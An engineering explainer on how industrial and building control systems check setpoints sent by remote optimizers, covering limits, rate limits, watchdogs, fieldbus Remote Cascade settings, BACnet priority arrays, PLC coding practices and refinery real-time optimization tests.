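# Local checks on remotely computed setpoints in industrial plants

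## Setpoints, remote optimizers and the checks between them

A setpoint is the target value that an automatic controller tries to hold, such as the temperature of the water leaving a chiller. In many plants, an operator or a simple on-site rule chooses it. In others, a remote optimizer calculates it to save energy or raise profit. A remote optimizer is software that runs outside the plant's control system, often in the cloud. The control system is the set of on-site computers that run the equipment. In process plants, it is a distributed control system (DCS) or programmable logic controller (PLC), and in buildings it is a building management system (BMS). Refineries already had optimizers above their controllers in the 1990s. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes Google's data-center cooling controller, which made the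 cloud version widely known.

An optimizer can miscalculate, its data can be wrong, and an intruder can take over its connection. Plants therefore check incoming setpoints locally. A local check is any on-site test that can accept, change or refuse a setpoint before equipment acts on it.

### A chilled-water plant

Many large buildings cool their rooms with chilled water. A chiller, a large refrigeration machine, cools the water, and pumps send it through coils that cool the air. Suppose the setpoint for the water leaving the chiller is 7 °C. A sensor measures the water's temperature, and a feedback controller computes the error, which is the difference between that temperature and the setpoint. If the water is at 8 °C, the controller raises the chiller's output, then reduces it as the error shrinks. Most such controllers are PID controllers, which add three terms: one proportional to the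 present error, one to the error accumulated over time, and one to the error's rate of change. The calculation is the same for a setpoint of 7 °C as for one of 12 °C, so the controller follows a bad setpoint as closely as a good one.

ASHRAE's *Supervisory Control Strategies and Optimization*, a handbook chapter from the American society of heating and cooling engineers, separates this local loop from a supervisory level above it, which chooses the setpoints. Choosing them well saves money. A chiller uses less electricity when it makes warmer water, but the coils then need more water or air to remove the same heat, which takes more pump or fan power. There is a similar trade-off at the cooling tower, where fans help release the building's heat outdoors. Faster fans return cooler water to the chiller, which reduces the chiller's power, but fan power grows with roughly the cube of the airflow.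 In ASHRAE's worked example, each chiller draws about 330 kW at full load, plus 6.6 kW for each degree Fahrenheit increase in the temperature of the water from the tower, and each tower fan draws 40 kW at high speed.

The cheapest balance changes with the cooling load and, to a lesser degree, the weather. A setpoint that was right at eight in the morning is usually a little wrong by three in the afternoon, so an optimizer keeps revising it. ASHRAE gives 15 minutes as an example of a decision interval for the tower. The handbook advises waiting longer between changes than the loop takes to settle, and staggering changes to linked setpoints, because otherwise the temperatures can start to oscillate.

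### The path of a setpoint

Building temperatures change slowly, so an optimizer has time to run a heavy calculation and exchange data over the internet. Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues (2026), in *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control*, say that several minutes are available between actions. In a common arrangement they describe, a cloud platform gathers data from chillers, pumps and sensors and suggests setpoints, which the building management system (BMS) applies through its ordinary control loops.

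In one cycle at the example plant, the BMS might send its latest readings off site at two o'clock, including water temperatures, flows, electric power and outdoor humidity. The optimizer predicts the power use for many candidate settings, discards those that break its own constraints, and picks 9 °C for the chilled water. It sends this setpoint to a gateway, the on-site computer that handles outside connections, and the BMS writes it to the chiller's controller. The water is now 2 °C colder than the target, so the controller reduces the compressor's output. As the water warms, valves at coils throughout the building open further to keep the air cool enough.

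A local check can sit at the gateway, in the BMS or in the controller itself. A check at the gateway covers only values that arrive through the gateway, so it does not cover a setpoint that someone types at an operator's screen or that an intruder already inside the plant network writes directly. Instrumentation Tools' *#8 PLC Best Practices*, which reproduces one item from a list of secure programming practices, recommends restricting values at the operator's screen and then testing them again in the PLC. Another solution is to allow only one path for setpoint changes. In *Narrow and Deep*, Joo and Kim (2026) let language-model agents change setpoints on a working air-handling plant in South Korea, and every command had to pass through one fixed piece of checking code.

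### Four kinds of check, three outcomes

Limits are the simplest kind of check. Each setpoint has a minimum and maximum permitted value, usually for physical reasons. ASHRAE explains that chilled water needs a minimum temperature so that it does not freeze inside the chiller, and a maximum so that it stays cold enough to dry the air. ASHRAE's *Addendum x to Guideline 36-2018* (2021), part of a guideline on standard control sequences, gives 60 °F (about 16 °C) as a typical maximum.

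A rate limit caps how fast a setpoint may change. *Scalable Supervisory HVAC Control for Linear Objectives* (2026) justifies the cap as a way to prevent abrupt temperature swings and help keep equipment within its capacity. A rate limit delays a bad setpoint but doesn't stop it. With a cap of 0.5 °C per 15 minutes, a wrong move from 7 °C to 12 °C still goes through in about two and a half hours unless someone notices. Joo and Kim's checking code prevents this by limiting the total change per hour and over the whole run, as well as the change at each step.

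A consistency check tests whether a setpoint makes sense given current measurements and equipment status, for example whether the chiller is running and whether the requested water temperature is low enough for today's humidity. Joo and Kim's code includes an unusual consistency check that looks for any recent change to the plant by a person, so that an agent does not overwrite what an operator has just done.

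The last kind of check is operator confirmation, in which a person must approve the setpoint before it takes effect. The operator may know things that no sensor reports, for instance that a contractor is working on pump 2. However, approving setpoints takes time and attention every few minutes for as long as the optimizer runs.

A check of any kind can accept the setpoint, change it or refuse it. Changing it usually means clamping, which replaces a value outside the check's limits with the nearest limit. A check that refuses a setpoint usually keeps the one already in force, but it can also switch the plant to a fallback, the on-site control rules that take over when remote setpoints are refused or missing. The controller in *ThermoLLM* (2026), a simulation study of a five-zone building, switches to rule-based setpoints as soon as the language model returns an invalid plan, without sending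 the model a second request. A check can't test a setpoint that never arrives, so the plant also needs a watchdog, a timer that ends remote control when fresh values stop coming.

A local check can handle an out-of-range setpoint by clamping it to the limit or rejecting it. If an optimizer sends 17 °C where the limit is 16 °C, clamping keeps most of the benefit. If it sends 400 °C, something is broken, and clamping would run the plant at the edge of its range because of a faulty value. Clamping can also disrupt setpoints that were calculated together. Johnson Controls' *Low level optimization*, the documentation of a commercial plant optimizer, describes a solver that verifies that the commands for the whole plant conserve energy, mass and momentum. If an on-site limit changes one flow setpoint in such a set, the plant receives a combination that the solver never tested.

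### Constraints above, interlocks below

The Johnson Controls solver is part of the optimizer, so it is not a local check in the sense used here. Most optimizers have built-in constraints. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026), for example, includes limits on temperatures and rates of change in its optimization. Such constraints let the optimizer search for the best permitted answer instead of having its answer cut down afterwards. But if the optimizer's model or sensor data is wrong, or an intruder has altered its software, the constraints may be wrong in the same way. Even without a fault, the plant can exceed a constraint when its equipment reaches full capacity. In the data-center study, the temperature of the returning water passed its 42 °C ceiling a few times when the pumps were already at full capacity, though it stayed below the equipment limit of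 45 °C.

On the other side of the local check, interlocks stop or block equipment when a dangerous condition is measured, whatever the setpoint. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers' *CCPS Process Safety Glossary* defines an interlock system as one that detects abnormal conditions or improper sequences and then halts further action or starts a correction. The British safety regulator HSE distinguishes trips, which detect that the plant has left its safe limits and return it to a safe state, from interlocks, which prevent an operator or control system from taking an action that might start a hazard. HSE expects both to be sufficiently independent of the control system.

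A local check tests a proposed setpoint, whereas an interlock responds to measured danger. Suppose an optimizer sends a chilled-water setpoint of −2 °C. A local check rejects it while the water is still at 7 °C. Without that check, the controller lowers the temperature until an interlock measures water close to freezing and shuts the chiller off. The chiller survives either way, but the shutdown leaves the building without cooling. Interlocks also cover dangers unrelated to setpoints, such as a failed pump, but they do not stop a setpoint that merely wastes electricity. Safety standards govern whether designers may credit a local check as a protective layer.

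### Kinds of bad setpoint

Bad setpoints differ in the information a check needs to catch them. The examples below come from the imaginary chilled-water plant.

| Kind | Example | Check with the best chance |
|---|---|---|
| Out of range | The optimizer sends 44, meaning °F, to a controller that works in °C | Limits |
| Too sudden | The setpoint jumps from 7 °C to 12 °C in one step | Rate limit |
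| Stale | The connection fails at noon and the noon value still applies at midnight | Watchdog |
| Computed from faulty sensor data | A humidity sensor sticks at zero, and the optimizer picks water too warm to dry the air | Consistency check against a second sensor |
| Acceptable singly but wrong in combination | Warmer water and lower airflow, each harmless alone, leave the rooms hot | Consistency check on the whole set |
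| Within limits but slowly harmful or wasteful | The chiller makes 5 °C water all through a mild spring | Operator, or a review of energy use |
| Malicious | An intruder sends the warmest permitted value during a heat wave | Depends on the form it takes |

The control system can apply a limit, a rate limit or a watchdog using only the setpoint's current value, its previous value and its arrival time. Faulty sensor data is harder to catch, since a consistency check relies on sensors too. Joo and Kim's plant had several untrustworthy sensors. A dew-point transmitter inside the test chamber read high, so nobody used it for judgments, and a humidity reading stuck at 0% once set off a cascade of equipment stops. If the local check uses the same bad sensor as the optimizer, it will miss the error and pass the setpoint.

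Checking a combination of setpoints requires a test that compares them. *ThermoLLM* requires each zone's heating setpoint to be lower than its cooling setpoint, because a zone with the two reversed could call for heating and cooling at once. The study's limits already keep heating setpoints at or below 23.25 °C and cooling setpoints at or above it, so the ordering test rules out only one more case, where both equal 23.25 °C. In a building where the two ranges overlap, the ordering test would be the only protection against reversed setpoints.

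Slow harm is probably the hardest kind to catch by testing values one at a time, because each value looks normal. One source is model drift, in which a model loses accuracy as the plant moves away from the conditions in its training data, and the model's setpoints gradually get worse. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies, lists drift among the risks of AI in plants. Malicious setpoints can take any of the other forms, and an intruder who knows the limits will stay inside them.

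### Missed bad setpoints and false rejections

A local check can fail in two ways. It can miss a bad setpoint, letting a harmful or wrong value through, or it can falsely reject a good setpoint by blocking or altering it, which includes clamping. The miss rate is a share of all bad setpoints, and the false rejection rate is a share of all good ones. A plant needs both rates to judge a check, because a check that rejects every setpoint has a miss rate of zero but also blocks every good setpoint.

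Tightening a check usually lowers the rate of missed bad setpoints but raises the rate of blocked good ones. Suppose a check sets an upper limit of 16 °C on the chilled-water setpoint. On a humid day, a setpoint of 14 °C passes, and the coils fail to dry the air. Lowering the limit to 10 °C would block that setpoint, but it would also block 14 °C on a dry, mild day, when it may be exactly right. No fixed limit works for both days. A consistency check that uses humidity measurements can distinguish them and so reduce both errors, but it depends on the humidity sensor.

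How often bad setpoints occur matters as much as the check's error rates. An optimizer that sends a value every 15 minutes sends about 35,000 a year. Suppose one in a thousand is bad, and a check catches every bad one but also refuses 1% of the good ones. It then stops about 35 bad setpoints a year and about 350 good ones. An operator who investigates the refusals will find nothing wrong in about ten out of eleven, and may well conclude that the limits are too tight.

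The harm from a false rejection varies widely. ASHRAE notes that total power hardly changes near the best tower airflow, so a check that shifts a value slightly there wastes very little. Blocking a large, justified change does more harm. One task in Joo and Kim's trial shows how a check can restrict such a change. The agent had to warm a test chamber by 0.6 °C by raising the supply-air setpoint. The setpoint's permitted range of 6 °C was wide enough to warm the chamber by about 1 °C, but a separate 3 °C cap on the total setpoint change limited the warming to about 0.5 °C. This was less than requested but still within the target band, which began at 0.3 °C.

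Across all 14 runs, the checking code refused 25 of 61 commands. Nobody sorted the refused commands into good and bad, so this figure does not measure how many bad setpoints the code caught or how often it refused good ones. Eleven of the refused commands were to change the chilled-water setpoint, which was off limits in those runs. Some of those eleven may have been sensible, since according to the plant's own operating knowledge, that setpoint should be adjusted together with the supply-air setpoint.

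## The remote-setpoint mode built into plant controllers

Many industrial controllers already have a mode for accepting setpoints from an outside computer, with settings that include limits and a watchdog, so engineers do not always have to write local checks themselves. FOUNDATION Fieldbus, a digital network standard for plant instruments, has a well-documented version of this mode. *FF Function Blocks* explains that ordinary devices on such a network run small standard programs, called function blocks, which exchange digital messages. The PID block contains the feedback controller.

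Rosemount's *Foundation Fieldbus Blocks* (2000), an instrument maker's manual, lists eight modes for the PID block, five of which matter here. In Manual, the operator sets the controller's output directly, for example how far a fuel valve opens. In Automatic, the operator enters a setpoint and the block calculates the output. In Cascade, another function block supplies the setpoint. In Remote Cascade, an outside computer writes the setpoint into a parameter named RCAS_IN. In Remote Output, the computer writes the output directly, so there is no setpoint to check. Each block has a list of permitted modes, so engineers who want the computer to send only setpoints can leave Remote Output off the list. According to Yokogawa's *FVX110 User Manual*, a similar PID block can enter a remote mode only if its list includes that mode.

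### The handshake

Before Remote Cascade begins, the block publishes its current setpoint in a second parameter, RCAS_OUT, and the computer starts from that value so that the changeover does not disturb the plant. Yokogawa requires this initialization to finish before the block enters the mode. The block also stays out of the mode if the incoming setpoint or the temperature measurement has a "bad" status, a quality label that travels with each value. In Schneider Electric's *Extended Proportional-Integral-Derivative (PIDX) Controller*, the block likewise requests initialization through the status of the value it sends back.

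Suppose an optimizer restarts after a weekend with an old setpoint of 178 °C in memory, while the heater it controls is at 165 °C. The handshake makes the optimizer start from 165 °C, but it doesn't prevent the optimizer from sending a setpoint of 178 °C a minute later.

Once remote control is running, the computer can still use RCAS_OUT to compare the setpoint it sent with the one the block is using. Rosemount defines RCAS_OUT as the setpoint after ramping, filtering and limiting. If the optimizer sends 178 °C and reads back 170 °C, something on site is holding the setpoint down. If the optimizer doesn't account for this difference, it will record the fuel use at 170 °C as the fuel use at 178 °C, and its model will become less accurate.

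### Limits that may not apply

The PID block has a high and a low setpoint limit, plus separate rate limits for upward and downward changes. Rosemount expresses the rate limits in the measurement's units per second. An engineer who wants 0.5 °C per minute must enter about 0.0083, and one who enters 0.5 by mistake allows 30 °C per minute. A value of zero turns the rate limit off, and the block then uses each new setpoint immediately. The block reports a configuration error if the high limit is below the low one, but it cannot detect a high limit that is too high for the equipment.

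The mode determines which of these limits apply to a remote setpoint. On Yokogawa equipment, all four apply in Automatic. In Cascade and Remote Cascade, the high and low limits apply only if an engineer has selected an option called "Obey SP Limits if Cas or RCas", and the option does not include the rate limits. Yokogawa's *YVP20S User Manual* also states that the limits normally restrict only setpoints entered through a human interface. An optimizer's setpoints can therefore bypass limits that appear on the screen.

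The rate limits are a bigger gap, since no option extends them to remote setpoints. The *PID Control Block Parameter List* for the PR 5350, another fieldbus device, confirms that rate limiting in control blocks works only in Automatic. In output blocks, which send the controller's signal to equipment such as a valve, it also works in Cascade and Remote Cascade. That slows the valve but does not change the controller's target temperature, so the valve still opens as far as it must to reach 190 °C.

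The defaults suit the arrangement Cascade is named after, in which one controller adjusts another's setpoint every second or so. A rate limit between the two would delay the outer controller's corrections and could make the loop oscillate. An optimizer that sends a value every 15 minutes doesn't need its changes applied that quickly, and it is more exposed to bad data and intruders than a neighboring controller.

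Rosemount does not list "obey limits" among the options its PID block supports, and warns that unsupported options appear on the screen in the same way as supported ones, so an engineer could tick the box and get no protection from it. The manual also doesn't make clear which modes the high and low limits apply in. The safest course is therefore to send the block an out-of-range remote setpoint before the plant starts up and see how it responds.

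On the user forum for DeltaV, Emerson's distributed control system, a user named Colin reported in *How do you ramp when in RCAS?* that setpoints moved gradually in other modes but jumped immediately to the new value in Remote Cascade. Another user, Andre Dicaire, advised ramping the setpoint at its source. This works for Colin because his source was a program inside the control system. With a remote optimizer, ramping at the source would put the rate limit in the same software that the local check is meant to guard against. A plant with a remote optimizer can instead put its own small ramping program between the gateway and the PID block.

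Other makers do limit remote setpoints. Schneider Electric's *Proportional-Integral-Derivative (PID) Controller* lists setpoint clamps for local, remote and supervisory modes. The block described in *SV variation rate & high/low limiter* applies its rate limit in automatic and cascade modes and also in CSV, the mode for setpoints from a computer. Limiting remote setpoints is therefore technically feasible, and a plant's protection depends partly on which brand of controller it uses.

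### A heater with limits of 150 and 180 °C

A hypothetical heater shows how much these settings matter. It is at 165 °C, with limits of 150 and 180 °C and a rate limit of 0.5 °C per minute in both directions. The optimizer requests either a sensible 178 °C or a nonsensical 190 °C. The table gives the resulting setpoint, and the heater's temperature will lag somewhat behind it.

| Checks active in remote mode | Request for 178 °C | Request for 190 °C |
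|---|---|---|
| None | 178 °C at once | 190 °C at once |
| Limits that clamp | 178 °C at once | 180 °C at once |
| Limits that clamp, and a rate limit | 178 °C after 26 minutes | 180 °C after 30 minutes |
| Limits that reject, and a rate limit | 178 °C after 26 minutes | Stays at 165 °C |

The 26 minutes are the 13 °C change divided by 0.5 °C per minute. A Yokogawa block behaves as shown in the top row with its default settings, and as shown in the second row with the "obey limits" option selected. The behavior in the other two rows requires extra logic or a different make of controller.

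Rejecting the nonsense request is better, because clamping would turn it into an instruction to run at the hottest permitted temperature. Clamping is better for a request of 181 °C from a slightly inaccurate model. A plant can combine the two by clamping values up to, say, 2 °C outside the limits and rejecting anything further away. The fieldbus option only clamps, so engineers who want rejection must program it ahead of the PID block.

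A rate limit also delays correct setpoint changes. If the material passing through the heater changes and the best temperature drops to 155 °C, the setpoint takes 20 minutes to get there, and the product may be overheated in the meantime. Separate upward and downward limits help. With a downward limit of 2 °C per minute, the same change takes five minutes, and heating remains slow. This suits equipment for which overheating is the main danger, but not processes in which rapid cooling causes cracking.

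A rate limit mostly gives someone time to intervene, but the operator needs a warning to use that time. Rosemount's block can raise an alarm when the measured temperature differs too much from the setpoint. With a threshold of 5 °C, the alarm sounds immediately if the setpoint jumps from 165 to 178 °C, but if the setpoint ramps at 0.5 °C per minute and the heater keeps up, the difference stays small and the alarm never sounds. A plant that adds a rate limit should therefore also have an alarm on the difference between the requested setpoint and the one in use.

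Small steps pass all of these checks. If the optimizer raises its request by 0.5 °C every minute, the setpoint reaches 180 °C in 30 minutes. Every value is inside the limits and every change is within the rate limit, so it makes no difference whether the check clamps or rejects requests that break a limit. An intruder could cause this, and so could an optimizer reacting to a temperature sensor whose readings are slowly drifting downward.

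A cap on total change, like the one in Joo and Kim's checking code, slows this down. Suppose the plant allows 5 °C per clock hour. The creeping setpoint then reaches 170 °C after 10 minutes, stays there until the next hour begins, and takes about 130 minutes in all to reach 180 °C. The sensible request for 178 °C now takes about 126 minutes instead of 26. If the cap instead applies to the distance from the last setpoint an operator approved, both stop at 170 °C until someone looks at them. The check treats the good and bad changes alike because the numbers it receives are nearly identical. Telling them apart requires some information about the plant, which statistical tests on setpoints and forward simulation are meant to supply.

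### When values stop arriving

The watchdog in Remote Cascade is a timer named SHED_RCAS. If the computer does not renew the setpoint before the timer expires, the status of RCAS_IN turns bad and the block "sheds", or drops to a less remote mode. Yokogawa's *FVX110 User Manual* describes four options for the mode it drops to.

| Shed option | What happens to the heater |
|---|---|
| Normal shed | Another function block supplies the setpoint (Cascade), or the block moves to another permitted mode |
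| Shed to Auto | The PID block keeps controlling the temperature, using a setpoint held on site |
| Shed to Manual | Automatic control stops, and the operator sets the fuel valve |
| Shed to retained target | Cascade if it was part of the selected mode, otherwise Automatic |

Manual mode is risky for an unattended heater because the fuel valve stays where it was, so the temperature rises if less material flows through. In Automatic, the controller would close the valve slightly. But if the block keeps the last remote setpoint, a bad value stays in force after the remote connection is lost. Engineers can avoid this by having the control system write a known good setpoint, such as 160 °C, whenever the block sheds.

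Each option comes in two versions, "normal return" and "no return". With normal return, Remote Cascade remains the block's target, so the optimizer regains control when good values resume. With no return, the target changes too, and someone must select Remote Cascade again. Normal return suits a connection that fails for a few minutes each week. No return is better if the failure was the start of an intrusion, because an operator has to decide whether remote control resumes. However, the optimizer may stay off for days because no one notices.

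The timer's length involves a similar choice. If the optimizer sends a value every 15 minutes, a 10-minute timer sheds between values even when the optimizer is working normally. A 40-minute timer tolerates one missed value but may keep a stale setpoint for 40 minutes. For unwanted shedding, Rosemount advises increasing the time if it is too short, but this also allows a stale setpoint to stay in use for longer.

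A gateway can also defeat the watchdog by accident. Some gateways might rewrite the latest setpoint to the block every few seconds, whether or not the cloud has sent a new one. The block's watchdog then won't expire while the gateway is running, even if the optimizer stopped hours ago. To prevent this, the gateway needs its own watchdog on the cloud connection and should stop writing setpoints when that watchdog expires.

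The check also depends on what counts as a "fresh" value. Yokogawa's timer requires the computer to renew the value, so a stuck optimizer that keeps sending 165 °C passes. A post in the DeltaV forum thread *EDC Block Modes (RCAS?)* describes shedding when the shed time is above zero and the value has not changed within it. Read literally, such a timer catches the stuck optimizer but also cuts off a healthy one whose best answer has been 165 °C all afternoon. A counter that the optimizer increases with every new calculation would distinguish the two cases, because it would keep rising while a healthy optimizer repeated the same setpoint.

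Operators also need a way to end remote control themselves. In Schneider Electric's extended controller, they cannot change the local setpoint while supervisory control is on, but they can trigger the fallback. This switches the controller to the same preselected mode it would enter if the supervisory program failed.

### Input checks written in the PLC

Where a PLC runs the equipment, engineers can program checks that go beyond the settings of a standard block. *Secure PLC Coding Practices* (2021), a list usually called the Top 20, gives advice on writing them. Fluchs (2021) announced its release in *Top 20 Secure PLC Coding Practices Available Now*. These checks are needed even though many PLC inputs measure a physical process and tend to stay within a natural range. *Building a Resilient World*, from the International Society of Automation (ISA), points out that setpoints, timers and counters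 can't be relied on to do so, and that no input can when someone is acting maliciously.

The eighth practice, on testing values in the PLC as well as at the operator's screen, includes two responses to an out-of-range value. The PLC can substitute a default that does not harm the process, or it can keep the last correct value and log the event, neither of which is clamping. In one example, a valve pressure must lie between 0 and 100, and the PLC replaces anything outside that range with 0. Zero would be a poor default for the heater, since a setpoint of 0 °C shuts off the fuel. A default of 160 °C would be safer, but one faulty message would still cool the heater by 5 °C. Keeping the last correct value leaves the heater at 165 °C.

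Keeping the last accepted setpoint is a problem if the optimizer keeps sending invalid values. The PLC rejects each one and the old setpoint becomes outdated, but an ordinary watchdog timer does not trip because messages are still arriving. The timer should therefore restart only when the PLC accepts a value.

*Secure PLC Coding Practices* also recommends tests of physical plausibility. One is to limit entries to what is practical or physically possible in the process, preferably in the PLC's own code. Another is to time an operation and raise an alert if it finishes much too early or too late. A third is to raise an inactivity alert when a value that normally varies stays the same for far too long. For the heater, an inactivity alert could detect that an optimizer has been sending 165 °C since yesterday. The alert only warns the operator, so a false alarm takes a few minutes of attention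 and does not block a good setpoint.

The PLC is a good place for consistency checks because it has the current state of the equipment and can test both what arrives and when, as explained in the practice on timers and counters. A setpoint of 170 °C is within the heater's limits, but the PLC can refuse it if the burner is off for maintenance. Peterson (2021), in *Its Out Top 20 Secure PLC Coding Practices*, gives paired signals as an example of a check typical of industrial systems, since a valve cannot be open and closed at the same time. If the PLC receives both signals, a sensor or its wiring may be faulty, and the PLC should not accept new setpoints that depend on that valve.

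Comparing sensors can reveal faulty measurements. The Top 20 suggests checking that the heat a boiler's burner adds matches the rise in temperature. In the heater, a thermometer that reads 10 °C low would lead the optimizer to choose setpoints that supply more heat than the process needs. Every setpoint might be within limits, but the fuel flow would no longer match the measured temperature rise. This test requires at least one accurate measurement, and the Top 20 states the assumption that an intruder has not altered all the sensors at once.

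Two further practices control how outside values enter the PLC. The first is to reserve an area of the PLC's memory as a buffer for external writes. The PLC confirms that the buffer is complete and doesn't mix old and new data before testing the values and passing them on. When an optimizer sends several setpoints that belong together, such as a temperature and a flow, this prevents the plant from running on only part of a new set. The second practice is to let third parties read and write only the data that the plant has explicitly made available. If contracts or operations rule out tighter restrictions, the list suggests using a separate PLC to receive the outside data and shield the one running the process.

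The list offers advice, not trial results, so it provides no miss rates or false rejection rates for these checks.

### Ranking commands in a building

Building controllers often use BACnet, a communication standard with a built-in way to settle conflicts between commands. OPC Foundation's *Command Prioritization* gives the example of a schedule, a facility manager and a service technician who may all try to control the same object. BACnet gives the object a priority array of 16 slots, ranked from 1 (highest) to 16 (lowest). Each command goes into the slot for its priority, and the controller uses the value in the highest-ranking filled slot. If all the slots are empty, the controller uses a stored default.

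Siemens' *Command Priorities and Priority Arrays* reserves levels 1 and 2 for manual and automatic life safety, level 5 for critical equipment control, level 6 for minimum on and off times, and level 8 for a manual operator. Most of the others are free for applications such as an optimizer. Beckhoff's *Command prioritization* explains that the sender withdraws a command by writing an empty value, NULL, into its slot. A command that arrives without a priority goes to level 16, the lowest.

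Suppose the chilled-water plant's default is 7 °C and the optimizer writes 9 °C at level 12. The plant uses 9 °C. An operator who needs drier air writes 6 °C at level 8, and the plant switches to 6 °C. The optimizer's later values still go into level 12 but have no effect. When the operator clears level 8, the plant immediately switches to the optimizer's latest value, without a handshake or a ramp. If the operator forgets to clear it, the override blocks every setpoint the optimizer sends, possibly for months.

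The array ranks commands without checking their values. If the optimizer writes 44 °C to slot 12 and the higher-priority slots are empty, the plant receives 44 °C unless another check stops it. The array also doesn't detect a lost connection, so the optimizer's last value stays in slot 12 if the connection fails. The plant returns to its 7 °C default only when something on site, such as a gateway with a timer, writes NULL to that slot.

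The ranking also depends on senders using the right level. An optimizer configured to write at level 8 shares a slot with the operator, and each overwrites the other's values. Chipkin's *Changing the BACnet Present Value* notes that any BACnet device or program can write to the writable properties of another. Siemens restricts this in its own system by tying access to each priority level to a user's privileges.

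Some setpoints have no priority array. According to Chipkin, analog outputs, such as a valve signal, always have one, but analog values, which a controller may use to store a setpoint, have one only if the vendor built it in. Without an array, each new write replaces the previous one. The operator's 6 °C would last only until the optimizer's next message, at most 15 minutes later.

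## Refinery optimizers and the statistical test on their results

A plant controller can be set to check a setpoint's size, rate of change and age. Refinery engineers worked on how to tell whether a newly calculated setpoint differs from the current one by more than measurement noise can explain.

Computers had been setting refinery setpoints for decades by then. In 1959, Texaco's refinery at Port Arthur, Texas, put a polymerization process under the closed-loop control of an RW-300 computer, meaning that the computer's results went to the equipment without a person entering them. The Computer History Museum's *Computers in Control* credits the system with more efficient operation and lower catalyst costs. According to the trade magazine Control Global, engineers generally consider Port Arthur the first online digital computer installation for a refining process.

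*How To Plan Computer Control* (Phister, 1959), written by an engineer at the computer's maker, describes how such systems worked. The computer read the plant's instruments, solved equations for the most profitable operation, and adjusted the setpoints of conventional pneumatic controllers. Auxiliary devices had to hold the setpoints at their current values if the computer was suddenly disconnected, and had to turn the computer off under specified abnormal conditions. Operators would then take over. Phister wanted them to stay in training for this, since it might happen only every couple of months. He argued that the equations did not need to be exact, because approximate ones, used full-time, would still do better than an operator's adjustments.

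### From plant data to new setpoints

The modern version is real-time optimization (RTO), in which software repeatedly fits a model to plant data and uses it to calculate the most profitable setpoints. *Performance Evaluation of Real Industrial RTO Systems* (Câmara, Quelhas and Pinto, 2016) examines RTO on crude distillation units, which separate crude oil into fractions by boiling point. The minimum time between RTO runs on these units is typically 30 minutes to two hours.

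A run begins with steady-state detection because most RTO models describe a plant whose conditions have settled. While a heater is warming up, some of its fuel goes into heating the metal, which would appear as poor efficiency in a steady-state model.

One common test compares two measures of variation in a signal's recent readings. The first, s², is the ordinary variance around the average. The second, s_d², is the average squared difference between one reading and the next. Their ratio is

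R = s_d² / s²

If the signal is random noise around a fixed level, R is about 2. If the signal drifts, successive readings stay close together while the whole series spreads out, so R is small. Ten readings that climb steadily from 160 to 169 °C have an s² of 9.17 and an s_d² of 1, so R is about 0.11 and the software postpones the run. Another test compares the average of the first half of the readings with the average of the second half. The software tests a list of signals and treats the plant as steady when a chosen percentage of them pass.

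The next step is gross-error detection, which looks for readings too far off to be ordinary noise. *Real-time reconciled simulation as decision support tool for process operation* (Galan, De Prada and colleagues, 2021) describes it alongside data reconciliation, which adjusts the remaining readings so that they agree with each other. Suppose one flowmeter shows 100 tonnes an hour entering a column, and two others show 60 and 43 leaving. If the meters are equally accurate, the smallest adjustments that balance the flows give 101 in and 59 and 42 out. If the last meter shows 80 instead of 43, the imbalance is 40 tonnes an hour. This is a gross error, and the software should discard the reading before it distorts the other two.

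The software then updates the model to account for dirty heat exchangers and worn pumps. It looks for the parameter values that bring the model's predictions closest to the readings, giving more weight to the more accurate sensors. It then searches for the most profitable setpoints (profit is the value of the products minus the cost of feed and energy) within limits on temperatures, product purity and equipment. Umesh Mathur, an engineer interviewed in Control Global's *Smart manufacturing for excellence in process plants*, says that closed-loop systems take these limits from the plant's DCS and that the models of large processes can have a million equations.

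The next step, results analysis, determines whether the new setpoints are used. Those that pass go to model predictive controllers, which coordinate many control loops using a model of how the plant responds over time. The controllers move the DCS setpoints toward the new targets minute by minute. Some plants have an operator approve the results before they go to the controllers.

Each step can stop a run. Steady-state and gross-error detection test the input data, and results analysis tests the calculated setpoints.

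### Testing for more than noise

Even if nothing in the plant changes, successive runs of the optimizer will give slightly different answers because the sensor readings contain noise. It might calculate 165.0 °C for a heater, then 166.3 °C, then 164.2 °C. Applying each result disturbs the plant without raising profit. Miletic and Marlin (1998), in *On-line Statistical Results Analysis in Real-Time Operations Optimization*, proposed a statistical test that accepts only changes too large to be caused by noise. In their case studies, the plant earned more with fewer setpoint changes.

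The test first needs an estimate of how much noise alone moves the calculated setpoints. Cheng and Zafiriou (2002), in *Results Analysis for Iterative Feedback Steady-State Optimization*, who adapted the method to another kind of optimizer, set out the calculation. Engineers collect readings between optimization runs and calculate their covariance matrix, U, which records how much each measurement varies and which ones vary together. They then work out how sensitive the setpoints are to the measurements. If K is the matrix of those sensitivities, the covariance matrix of the calculated setpoints is

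Q = K U Kᵀ

In conventional RTO, K is the product of two matrices, one for the effect of measurements on the model's parameters and one for the effect of parameters on the setpoints. Suppose a 1 °C thermometer error shifts the heater's estimated efficiency by 0.2 percentage points, and each percentage point shifts the best setpoint by 3 °C. The thermometer error then shifts the setpoint by 0.6 °C. If the thermometer's noise has a standard deviation of 2 °C, the calculated setpoint has a standard deviation of 1.2 °C.

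The proposed change is then measured against this expected scatter with a quantity called Hotelling's T²:

T² = (u_new − u_now)ᵀ Q⁻¹ (u_new − u_now)

u_now is the list of setpoints in force, and u_new the list the optimizer has just calculated. With a single setpoint, T² is the square of the ratio of the change to its standard deviation. With several, Q⁻¹ also accounts for setpoints that noise tends to move together.

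The control limit for T² is

UCL = [m(N + 1)(N − 1) / (N(N − m))] × F(m, N − m)

where m is the number of setpoints, N is the number of readings used to estimate U, and F is a value from a standard statistical table at the chosen confidence level. The limit is higher when N is small, because a few readings give a less reliable estimate of the noise. If T² is above the limit, the plant gets the new setpoints. Otherwise it keeps the old ones.

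For two setpoints, 50 readings and a 99% level, F is 5.06 and the limit is 10.53. If the current setpoints are right and the noise estimate is accurate, about one run in a hundred will pass the test by chance. An optimizer that runs every two hours would make a pointless change about every eight days.

This test misses a bad setpoint when it passes a change driven by noise, and it makes a false rejection when it holds back a real improvement.

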